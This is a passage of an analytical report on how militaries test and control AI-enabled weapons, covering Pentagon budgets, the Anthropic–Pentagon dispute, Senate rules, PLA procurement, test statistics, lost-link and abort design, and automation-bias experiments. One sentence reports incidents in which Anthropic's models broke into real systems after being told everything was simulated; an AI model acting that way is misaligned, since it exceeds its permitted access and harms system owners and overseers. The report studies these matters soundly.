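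Only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion was in the regular budget. Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, noted that the rest depended on a separate spending bill that Congress might not pass. The blog put the request for all drone and counter-drone work at about $74 billion. Even if Congress provides much less, the request shows the department's priorities.

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a four-star headquarters. The command needs authorisation from Congress. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command partly operational by 1 October. The planners wrote that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't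 legislate in time. The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while making the enemy spend more than the United States does.

A commander with cheap drones can send three at the same tank and accept that one will miss. Using Patriot missiles this way would be ruinously expensive. However, a cheap drone that attacks the wrong soldiers does as much damage as an expensive one. The new command may therefore care less about how often its drones fail harmlessly but still care a great deal about unintended engagements. A single headquarters could also make testing and training more consistent, though its mission statement lists speed, scale and cost as the priorities.

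### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon argued about reliability with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic worked with the military but ruled out the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to run them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability. Pentagon officials answered that they did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but objected to a private company deciding how the armed forces may use a lawful tool. When Anthropic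 would not give way, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

The Pentagon's argument has some merit even for someone who cares mostly about safety. A military can't rely on software that its supplier may restrict in the middle of a war, and NSPM-11 requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable or change an AI system without the government's approval. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, though it names none. But Anthropic's point was about whether the technology worked well enough, and a use being lawful doesn't settle that. The CFR analysis leaves open whether the authority to set such limits belongs to the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress.

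Neither side said it wanted current models to choose targets and attack alone, but they disagreed about who could enforce that limit. As with the test office, the department resisted a check it did not control.

### The Senate's rules

Congress has pushed back to some extent. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with rules for autonomous weapons, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes. Besides "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from existing policy, the draft requires that:

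- operators can supervise a system, intervene and end an attack
- the system has a fail-safe that lets people take manual control
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- the department maintains a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft would also put the existing review process into law and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The same draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, which suggests that senators' support for control and stopping mechanisms does not depend on doubts about the weapons. However, the draft would have the independent test office check that systems work against an adaptive enemy, and the administration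 wanted to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

### What the PLA is buying

The evidence on China is thinner. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, or invitations to bid for a contract, that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It focuses on command, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to recognise ships, submarines and ground targets.

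Many of the requests set short deadlines of three to six months, but most of the budgets were small, and the authors think the PLA was largely buying prototypes and experiments. A short deadline for a prototype does not mean that the finished product will go untested. Building many cheap prototypes is one way to find out early what fails. At least one request, for software to detect faked videos, also included three benchmark datasets, which are standard collections of examples for measuring performance. Many requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which suggests that speed was not the buyer's only concern.

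The study found no requests for major weapons, largely left robotics and autonomous vehicles for later work, and had no access to classified documents. It also could not determine whether the projects had worked or whether the PLA had adopted the results. The study is therefore good evidence that the PLA is in a hurry to experiment, but it does not show that the PLA issues untested weapons. The journal articles that Bresnick analysed earlier don't show this either, although their authors complained about missing standards and test facilities.

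The study also gives an example of how one country's speed puts pressure on another. Probasco and her colleagues argue that China's short deadlines should encourage the United States to reform its own purchasing and experiment faster. (They also recommend talks with China, which they think could help establish minimum technical standards for systems that advise commanders.) A Chinese analyst who read about the Pentagon's $54.6 billion request could easily conclude that China should move faster too. Either side can feel that it is running out of time even if the other skips no tests.

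In the race model, a bitter rival that is slightly behind is the most likely to gamble, and many of the Chinese specialists in Bresnick's sample believed China was behind. Yet the best-documented cuts to testing are American. That may only be because the United States publishes audits and China doesn't, but it is a reason not to assume that corner-cutting is mainly a Chinese problem.

### What gets cut first

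The American record suggests that a testing or control practice survives competitive pressure when it helps the people who build or command the weapon. A commander notices at once if he can't call off a drone, and a stopping mechanism adds little delay once engineers have built it. The White House demands controllability even as it orders faster adoption of military AI, and senators from both parties want operators to be able to end an attack. The Chinese Communist Party has its own reason to keep the ability to stop an attack.

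The Department of War also wants to spend more on testing that helps engineers make a weapon work. Its 2027 request, which would cut the independent office by two-thirds, asks for $3.8 billion for test science and technology, up from $1.7 billion, and $1.2 billion for central investment in testing, up from about $0.8 billion. These programmes cover many kinds of weapon, not only those that use AI. The administration is evidently willing to pay for tests, but less willing to pay for someone outside the programme to judge the results.

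Independent review, oversight of the fastest programmes and public reporting weakened first. Trials for rare conditions, such as the drone's winter trials, are probably vulnerable too, because they take a long time and usually find little, though the American figures don't show them separately. This is a problem for the proposal, because a rival can't see a manufacturer's private tests and learns mostly from what outside reviewers publish. For decades, the independent office published unclassified annual reports on how American weapons performed in tests, and planners in Beijing could read them. By 31 July 2026, according to Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had removed all of these reports from the independent office's website.

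## How a military tests an AI weapon

Many of the Pentagon's rules and much of its advice for testing AI weapons are still public, though its old test reports may be offline. Different offices wrote these documents, and none covers a weapon from start to finish. Together they give a fairly clear idea of how the Pentagon would test the loitering drone from earlier, which searches a valley for tanks. In this example, the drone recognises tanks with a neural network trained on labelled images.

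### The requirement and the data

The army first has to write down what the drone must do, in terms that can be tested. It might require the drone to mark at least 90 per cent of the tanks it flies over, by day, in rain or snow, and to mistake no more than 2 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. "Recognises enemy tanks reliably" is too vague to show whether a drone has passed. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often subjective, incomplete or "untestable". *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated, but gives no numbers and leaves officials to set minimum thresholds.

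A requirement can be precise and still be wrong. Testing whether the Patriot could recognise anti-radiation missiles from all over the world would not have prevented it from shooting down the Tornado.

The military then tests the trained network. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, separates four sets of data. Developers train the network on the first set and use the second to adjust its settings. They share the third with the testers, so that both sides measure the finished network in the same way. The testers keep the fourth to themselves, because developers who could see it would tend to tune the network to it, even unintentionally. This set shares no examples with the others and includes faulty inputs and conditions absent from the training data.

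Suppose the hidden set has 1,000 images of vehicles, and 100 of them are tanks. The network marks 90 of the tanks and mistakenly marks 10 of the other 900 vehicles. Its recall, the share of real tanks that it finds, is 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of marked vehicles that really are tanks, is also 90 per cent, so it meets the requirement. If the drone then flies over a valley with 10 tanks and 1,000 other vehicles, perhaps because refugees are on the road, the same software with the same error rates marks 9 tanks and about 11 other vehicles. Its precision falls to 45 per cent.

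Tests on images are cheap, and they are good at exposing particular weaknesses, such as poor performance in snow. They can't show how the whole drone behaves in flight, or whether the images resemble what it will see in the war where it is used.

### Simulation and field trials

In a simulation, the drone's software can fly thousands of missions over an artificial valley while testers add jamming or cut the radio link mid-dive. Nobody gets hurt, so the Department of Defense recommends simulation for rare and dangerous conditions and for exploring how a system fails. Testers can also combine real and simulated parts, such as a real operator at a real console with a computer-generated drone and tanks.

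The test results are only as reliable as the simulation of the valley. If the network processes simulated snow differently from real snow, ten thousand successful simulated missions are little evidence of how the weapon will perform in winter. The department therefore requires separate evidence that a simulation is accurate enough for its purpose, and some of that evidence has to come from real flights.

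Engineers then fly real drones on a test range, mainly to find and fix faults. The Pentagon calls this developmental testing. The engineers might send drones without warheads at dummy tanks and record what the software detected and decided at each moment. According to the 2025 guidebook, removing the operator shifts much of the responsibility for safety to the designers, developers and testers. The trials show whether the sensors, software and airframe work together in real weather. They are weaker evidence of how the drone would perform in combat, because the people flying it know it unusually well and no one is trying to hide the dummy tanks.

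In operational testing, a separate test organisation hands the drone from the engineers to an ordinary unit of soldiers, while other troops play an enemy who jams its signals and puts out decoys. Under the manual, testers must measure the system's accuracy, how often it does things it was not supposed to do, and how well its users can predict its actions. They must also check whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour. This stage is the most likely to catch problems like those on the Gettysburg, where the people on watch did not know that their identification equipment was down.

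An operational test is still an exercise. The military can afford only so many flights, the soldiers know that evaluators are watching, and the mock enemy can use only the tricks it has thought of. Testing also doesn't ensure that anyone fixes the problems it reveals, as the Army's experience with the Patriot showed.

### Legal review and approval

Under the Department of Defense directive, lawyers review the drone before formal development begins and again before troops receive it, to check whether it is consistent with the law of war and other applicable law. They need the test results to do this properly. Whether soldiers can direct the drone at tanks without endangering too many civilians depends partly on how often it confuses a tank with a bus, and in what conditions. Even if a review establishes that there is a lawful way to use the drone, a commander could still use it unlawfully.

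Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Both times, the three include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The drone would need their approval if it could select its own targets, even with an operator supervising, but not if an operator always had to select the target.

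The directive also exempts from senior review some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks. The Patriot in automatic mode would probably be exempt, although mistakes by this kind of weapon are the best documented. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive's testing rules apply whether or not the officials review the weapon. Their approval makes particular people responsible for deciding that the evidence about the drone is good enough, but it adds no new evidence.

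### Monitoring and retesting

Once the drone is in service, the enemy repaints its tanks, winter comes, and the images from the drone's camera look less and less like the ones used in training. Engineers call this data drift. The Department of Defense wants programmes to detect it early and testers to support safeguards such as automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version of the software. Monitoring can reveal problems that no trial anticipated, but only after the drone has met them in the field. A loitering munition is also hard to monitor because it destroys itself in a successful attack, leaving investigators with only the data it sent back.

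After a software change, the directive requires testers to check that "critical safety features have not been degraded". With conventional software, engineers can often show that a change affected only one part of the program. Retraining a network may alter a large share of its parameters, so after an update to help it recognize tanks in snow, testers also need to retest how well it recognizes trucks in summer. Automated tools can repeat the image tests and simulations overnight, but field trials take much longer.

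A weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive doesn't say how much difference is substantial. An army that updates its drones every few weeks will have to make this judgement often, and has an interest in deciding that each update is minor.

### How many trials are enough

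Suppose the army wants to show that the drone is 99 per cent reliable, and counts a flight as a failure if the drone attacks anything other than a tank. If each flight succeeds with probability *R*, independently of the others, the probability of *n* successes in a row is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *R*ⁿ. A bad drone could pass by luck. For a confidence of *C*, the testers need enough flights that a drone with reliability *R* or lower would have at most a 1 − *C* chance of getting through them all:

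*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives the number of trials, which the testers round up:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

With *R* at 0.99 and *C* at 0.95, this comes to 298.1, so the drone must complete 299 flights without a failure. Showing 99.9 per cent reliability at the same confidence takes 2,995 flights, and each additional nine in the reliability figure multiplies the number by about ten. If every flight used up a $50,000 drone, 299 flights would cost about $15 million and 2,995 flights about $150 million.

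A good drone can also fail the test. One that is 99.9 per cent reliable has roughly a one in four chance of failing at least once in 299 flights. Testers can plan for this by allowing one failure, but they then need 473 flights to show 99 per cent reliability.

Such numbers fall far short of what a war can demand, as the Patriot's record in Iraq shows. Its estimated accuracy there was 99.9999 per cent, and demonstrating that in advance would have taken about three million trials without an error. Testers could run that many only with recorded data or a simulation, so the result would depend on the quality of the data or the simulation.

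Even 299 perfect flights support the claim only for conditions like those of the test. If they all took place over one dry valley in July, they don't show how the weapon performs over other terrain or in other weather. Suppose ten conditions matter, such as weather, light and terrain, and each can take three values. That makes 59,049 combinations, and flying 299 trials in each would take almost 18 million flights. Testers can instead choose flights so that every pair of values from different conditions occurs together at least once, which in this example takes fewer than 20 flights. This is a good way to find faults that appear only when two conditions combine, such as snow and dusk, but it doesn't prove reliability, because each pair may occur only once.

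The formula's assumption of independence can also be wrong, because drones with the same software are likely to make the same mistakes. If one drone misidentifies a snow-covered bus, every drone in the swarm may do the same, so a commander who sends three at the same target is less protected against error than multiplying the probabilities would suggest.

### What is hard about testing AI

The arithmetic is the same for any weapon, but testers of an AI weapon have less evidence beyond the trials themselves. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes programs that follow hand-written rules as "just software", for which standard methods are adequate. Testers can read the criteria in rules like the Patriot's and concentrate on cases near the boundaries. But an image-recognition network may have hundreds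 of millions of parameters, most of which mean nothing to a reader. The guidebook concludes that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, and that generalising from particular tests is hard. The drone's earlier successes may therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform when it meets a vehicle or a kind of weather that was missing from its training.

An enemy makes this worse by deliberately looking for failures. The drone might fail in one of every thousand random encounters because a certain paint pattern fools it. An enemy that discovers the pattern will paint it on every tank, making the failure common. American testers must therefore attack the system themselves, for example by corrupting its training data or showing it deceptive images. If the system survives, they know that those attacks failed, but more trials can't tell them how often it would fail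 against a trick they haven't thought of.

Updates weaken the evidence from earlier trials. Strictly speaking, 299 flights with last month's network show only the reliability of that network. Discarding them after every small correction would be excessive, and testers can reasonably give them some weight if the new version does equally well on the image tests. Testers have to judge how much weight, because the formula doesn't determine it. The directive makes the problem harder by requiring the department to show that it can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This ability is valuable in a war, but each correction creates a version with a shorter test record.

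General-purpose models are even harder to test. The same language model might summarise sensor reports and help plan a drone attack. Because it has no fixed task, testers have no complete requirement to test it against and no obvious set of inputs to sample from, and rewording a request may change its answer. Tests can also be difficult to keep separate from the real world. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems after testers had told them that everything was simulated.

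### American guidance in 2025 and 2026

The two guidebooks advise testers, while the directive and the manual set requirements. Their common theme is that testing should start early and continue throughout a system's life, with less reliance on one large trial at the end. The guidebook on autonomous systems also recommends dividing the evidence by task. A drone might be certified to search open country by day before anyone relies on it in a city at night. This makes statistical sense because it limits claims about the system to the conditions that testers have covered.

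The guidance has a large gap. The manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and the AI guidebook leaves its particular problems to later editions. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Some of the AI pilots that have flown the X-62A, a modified American F-16, were trained this way. These exclusions accurately reflect how immature the tests are, but the White House is in a hurry to adopt the most advanced commercial models.

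The US Department of War asked companies for a tool that would test AI models continuously, including against deliberate attacks and in tasks where the models act as agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. The White House deadline for standard test methods fell in early October 2026, though officials have to publish them only "where appropriate".

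Rules for testing weapons in general are changing too. GAO made 13 recommendations, including more repeated testing, more user involvement and the use of digital twins, which are detailed computer models of particular systems. The department agreed with seven and partly agreed with five. According to GAO, the department planned as of March 2026 to revise its policies by the end of the year. There may not be enough people to apply them, because the independent test office, which issued the manual in 2024, has lost much of its staff.

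### What is public about Chinese standards

In February 2022, Xi Jinping signed general regulations for testing PLA equipment, which analysts in Chinese state media expected to improve weapons and combat capability (Grevatt, *China introduces equipment testing guidelines*). The detailed requirements would normally appear in China's national military standards (GJB). If a GJB standard for testing AI weapons exists, it does not appear to be public.

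The closest public documents come from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a professional society. In September 2025 it issued the standard *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems*. Some of the drafters came from Beihang University, a leading aerospace university in Beijing, and from institutes in the shipbuilding, weapons and military electronics industries. Others came from an airline maintenance company, China Agricultural University and the University of Warwick in Britain. Standards from professional societies are generally voluntary, and this one covers both civilian and military uses.

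An American tester would recognize much of its content. Developers must not use the final test data for training or tuning. Tests must cover extreme conditions and combinations of several disturbances, and the listed methods include deceiving the sensors and placing adversarial patches, which are printed patterns designed to fool a network. The system must have a fallback for uncertain outputs, such as human review or a cautious choice. Operators must watch for declining performance and keep at least one stable earlier version.

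The standard also proposes a measure of how well a set of data covers the conditions of use. It divides those conditions into boxes, such as one for snow at dusk on flat ground, and calculates the share of boxes that contain any data. The drone with ten conditions would have 59,049 boxes. The measure helps find gaps, but a single image is enough to fill a box, so high coverage is far from proof of reliability. Another measure divides the number of failures by the number of times the software had to act. On its own, this gives the same perfect score for ten successful attempts as for ten thousand.

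CICC defines "reliability" as the ability to perform acceptably despite changing data, hostile interference or failed components. The White House would call much of that "robustness". American and Chinese engineers could therefore agree that a drone must be reliable but have different tests in mind, which supports CSET's view that talks should begin with definitions.

Several related CICC standards followed within months. *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025) covers verification tests for groups of uncrewed systems. Others cover functional safety and testability (how easily testers can examine a system). The maintainability standard, *复杂智能系统维护性技术要求* (2025), is more closely tied to the military. It cites a GJB standard on reliability terms, and the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, which designs fighter jets, helped produce it. So Chinese defence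 engineers are evidently working on the same problems as the Americans. The standards don't show whether the PLA requires these tests or what it does with a weapon that fails them.

Chinese research papers give a little more detail. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Discussion on the Test of Intelligent Equipment System*, argue that testing will matter more as weapons become more complex and their interactions produce behaviour that is hard to predict. *Recent Progress of AI-Based Intelligent Air-Confrontation Technology Test and Verification Framework* (2025) comes partly from the Chinese Flight Test Establishment, which tests aircraft in Xi'an. It says that most AI for air combat has not left the laboratory, and that some algorithms perform poorly in extreme weather and under electronic interference. It proposes a sequence much like the American one, from requirements through ground tests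 to flight, and uses the American X-62A as one of its main examples.

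## Limits on behaviour, stopping a weapon and the human operator

Tests cannot cover every situation an AI weapon will meet, so armed forces also limit what the weapon may do and try to keep a way of stopping it. Designers can build these controls into a loitering drone in several ways, some of which stop working when an enemy jams the drone's radio link.

### Limits set before launch

Before launching a drone, a commander can confine it to an area, set a time limit and list the kinds of target it may attack. The drone's software checks its position, clock and camera images against these limits, and the drone breaks off if it is about to exceed one.

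A time limit also limits the area a weapon can reach. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for ten minutes can reach any point within about 17 kilometres of its launch, an area of about 870 square kilometres. In two minutes it can reach only about 35 square kilometres, because the area shrinks with the square of the time. The commander's knowledge of the area is more current after two minutes than after ten.

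Each limit can fail in a different way. An enemy can broadcast false satellite-navigation signals that make the drone miscalculate its position and cross the boundary. A clock is much harder to interfere with. A list of permitted targets depends on the network's ability to recognise them, so it does not protect a bus that the network has classified as a tank. All three limits also cause the drone to miss some targets, such as tanks that arrive late or stop just outside the area.

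The 2012 American directive on autonomous weapons required a limit only on time, and the 2023 version added a geographic limit. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, concludes in *NOTEWORTHY* that the Department of Defense can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and area. But the directive sets no maximum for either.

Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, would go much further. They catalogued 24 loitering munitions and argue that longer flights over larger areas have made it harder to predict where, when and against whom such weapons use force. They want a treaty that limits flight time and area, keeps autonomous versions out of populated places and forbids their use against people. They would also ban machine learning in targeting, which would rule out the drone in this example.

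### Abort commands and lost links

According to Bode and Watts, manufacturers advertise most existing loitering munitions as having a two-way link, through which an operator approves each strike and can still call it off. When the operator aborts a strike, the drone pulls out of its dive and goes back to circling.

A command to abort an attack can arrive too late. A drone diving at 50 metres a second covers 100 metres in the two seconds that an operator might need to react, and it can no longer pull out once it is close to the ground. The command may also never arrive, or an enemy may imitate it to call off a legitimate attack. Relying on an abort command also limits the weapon's range, because hills and the curvature of the Earth block a direct radio link, and it requires someone to watch the screen.

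An off switch on the weapon avoids the radio problem, but someone has to be there to press it. Under the 2012 directive, a supervised weapon that defended a base could skip senior review only if people were stationed with it, which meant they could shut it down by hand. Scharre points out that since 2023 a network connection has been enough. This is practical for weapons on uncrewed ships, but a cyberattack that makes such a weapon malfunction might also prevent operators from turning it off.

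Because links often fail, engineers program a response in advance. The manual for one commercial drone, from DeltaQuad, lists typical options: ignore the loss, circle on the spot, fly home, land immediately or terminate the flight. By default, the drone flies home after 60 seconds without a signal. The delay is needed because a drone that turned back at every brief interruption would rarely finish a mission.

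Flying home roughly halves the drone's attack range, because it must save battery for the return. The drone also needs its home position, which the vendor TacLink C2 warns it may lack if satellite reception is poor. If it does get back, soldiers have to handle a live warhead. Breiner and Ferran (2024) note in *L-297 Loitering Munitions*, written for NATO's munitions safety centre, that no existing safety programme is a good match for weapons that can return for reuse.

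The 2012 directive explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not attack anything an operator had not already selected. The Department of Defense left this requirement out of the 2023 version. Engineers lost a clear design rule, but the omission probably changed little, because under both versions a drone that chose its own targets after losing its link would generally need senior approval.

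### Self-deactivation and override software

A weapon can also shut itself down, for example when a timer expires, its battery runs low or its software detects a fault. A drone then disarms its warhead, crashes somewhere empty or blows itself up. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI call for the ability to deactivate systems "that demonstrate unintended behavior", but a weapon can do this for itself only if its software detects the problem. A drone that classifies a bus as a tank with high confidence detects no fault. The shutdown mechanism may also fail and leave a live warhead in a field, and every false alarm wastes a drone.

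Override software is a separate and usually much simpler program that sits between the neural network and the drone's controls. If the network issues a command that would send the drone into a forbidden zone or towards a listed hospital, the override blocks it. American F-16s have a similar system that briefly takes the controls when the jet is about to fly into the ground. Because engineers write the override's rules by hand, they can test it far more thoroughly than the network.

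The check adds only a fraction of a second, but it often depends on the same sensors as the network. A rule against attacking ambulances won't help if the check relies on the network to identify vehicles and the network has mistaken an ambulance for a tank. A rule based on location is more reliable, as long as the drone can determine its position. An enemy who learns the rules can exploit them, for example by parking tanks beside a hospital.

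### A lost link 30 seconds before impact

Suppose a drone is diving at 50 metres a second towards a tank its operator has selected, and the link fails 30 seconds before impact, when the drone is 1.5 kilometres away. Before it hits, a bus could pull up beside the tank, or headquarters could discover that the tank is friendly. With DeltaQuad's default delay of 60 seconds, the drone would hit the tank before any lost-link response began, so a weapon's designers have to choose a much shorter delay for the final dive.

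In a war, the commander who launched the drone and the rival who owns the tank would see the options roughly like this:

| After the link fails, the drone | Commander | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| returns | Loses the attack but may recover the drone | Good: jamming has saved the tank |
| circles | Can finish the attack if the link recovers, but the drone uses up battery and may be shot down | Bad: an armed drone stays overhead |
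| continues | Usually best: the attack goes ahead as ordered | Worst |
| self-destructs | Usually worst: loses both the attack and the drone | Best, if nobody is underneath |

The commander would probably choose to let the drones continue. Suppose the enemy jams 50 of every 100 attacks in their last 30 seconds, and the commander would have called off one of those 50. If the drones continue, one unwanted attack goes ahead, whereas if they break off, 49 wanted attacks fail.

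In a crisis before a war, the commander may prefer the drone to return, because leaders change their minds more often than in wartime and a single unwanted strike could start the fighting. The rival would probably prefer this too, since a self-destructing drone might look like an attack and a circling one might provoke its troops to shoot.

The rival would also benefit from knowing in advance what the drone will do. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a student project on civilian airspace, describes a similar problem: manufacturers use different lost-link procedures, so air traffic controllers find it hard to predict where a drone will go. But an army that announces that its drones go home when they lose their link tells its enemy how to defeat them. It would lose much less by announcing this for peacetime patrols, when the drones are not supposed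 to attack anyway.

### What an operator needs

Even with a perfect link, operators can control a weapon only if they have enough time, the right information, an understanding of how the system behaves and a working means to intervene. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held their fire, but they knew too little about what was in the sky.

An operator who supervises many weapons has little time to judge each target. If one person watches 20 drones and each marks a possible target once a minute, that leaves three seconds per target. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett (2026) argues that military operations already move faster than people can follow unaided. She proposes that people approve actions that risk escalation but merely supervise where speed matters more.

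The Department of Defense directive requires displays that report the system's status and make clear which actions belong to the operator and which to the system. Operators need the status report because someone who doesn't know that the communications link is down may believe that an abort command has worked. The directive also requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

It is harder to ensure that the operator understands the system. In a 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, a commander has 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's AI model has recommended, and the military lawyer has 30 seconds to advise. The screen shows a confidence of 0.94, but the commander did not build or review the model and cannot fully check it. The number means little to someone who doesn't know how often the model is right when it shows 0.94.

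The article proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, the confidence, the model's name and the source of its data, and that the commander acknowledge each one. A second officer would have to approve the riskier strikes. These steps would improve the decision but use up some of the 90 seconds. The author also reminds officers that they "can say no". An operator who expects to be punished for pressing an abort button is unlikely to press it.

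### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment that tested both among roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples covered only city dwellers.

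Participants had to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten real rounds. In each, they saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and gave an answer. In most rounds they then got advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and varied at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then change their answer.

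People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. People who did badly in practice also changed their answers more often. When the adviser was still in testing, participants were more likely to follow an AI than a human, but they trusted a well-tested human most.

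These percentages count everyone who switched answers, whether to a right or a wrong one, so they are not error rates. Only 25 participants got both quiz questions about AI right, so the results at the top of the scale are based on few people. The participants were also members of the public, not soldiers.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. This time the researchers separated right advice from wrong, using the easier rounds in which participants could check the answer themselves.

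When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public did so in 9 per cent. For only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. Both groups wrongly stuck to their first answer in about 45 per cent of disagreements, so they rejected an even higher share of the correct advice. Rejecting correct advice can also kill people, and Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

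The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to comparable members of the public. Telling operators about test results may therefore improve human control, although in this experiment "extensively tested" was only a label and the advice was no more accurate.

The comparison cannot show that military training caused the difference. The cadets did the experiment in 2025 and the public in 2022, before chatbots became widespread, and the public sample came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because the task does not require knowledge of technology. However, the cadets were volunteers and had been much better at the task during practice. The experiment also did not test what happens when a machine misses a threat and the operator fails to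 notice.

Real operators may defer more than the participants did. Everyone in the experiments gave their own answer before hearing the advice, while a drone operator may see a box around a vehicle before forming an opinion. Reliability can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people make more of these mistakes when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If a drone has been right 500 times in a row, its operator will probably check the next target less carefully.

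### Jamming in Ukraine

Drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Most of them need a continuous link to a person, and they usually crash or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts it. Jamming gives both armies a strong reason to want more autonomy, because a drone that needs no link can still attack. More autonomy would also save labour, since a single drone attack can take three to six people.

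Automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine. CSIS considers Russia closest to full autonomy, with the V2U drone, but its account is inconsistent, because it calls the V2U fully autonomous and also concludes that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself. Both armies also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The cable keeps the operator in control but limits range and can snag or break.

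Jamming disables abort and recall commands before other means of control, so the operator can no longer correct a mistake after launch. Lost-link behaviour, which is what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator, becomes part of almost every mission. If the enemy jams constantly, a drone that always turns back is useless, so an army will tend to let its drones continue.

Time limits, self-deactivation and override software still work because they are on board the drone. Area limits work only if the drone can find its position without satellite signals, for example by comparing the ground below with stored images. Limits on target type still apply, but the network's mistakes become more dangerous because nobody can check the picture. The operator now does their work before launch, when they have more time to think but no current view of the target.

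An army that jams its enemy's drones encourages the enemy to build drones that nobody can call back. It is still likely to keep jamming, because stopping current attacks matters more to it than how the enemy designs future drones.

CSIS also argues that armies need to control the software that assigns targets to groups of drones, as well as the drones. Stopping one drone achieves little if the software immediately sends another to the same target. A stop command to the software could prevent further launches, but it would not reach drones already flying where communications are jammed.

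## What the United States and China officially mean by human control

The American and Chinese governments both say that people will stay in charge of AI weapons. Neither has a public rule that a person must approve each attack, and they describe the power to stop an attack differently. The American directive on autonomous weapons is a binding order to the Department of Defense, while China's statements are diplomatic papers addressed to other states. If the Chinese military has an equivalent order, it does not appear to be public.

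### Human judgment in the American directive

The central requirement of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The directive does not define "appropriate", which the US government says is deliberate. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the government called the word "a flexible term" because the right level can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon.

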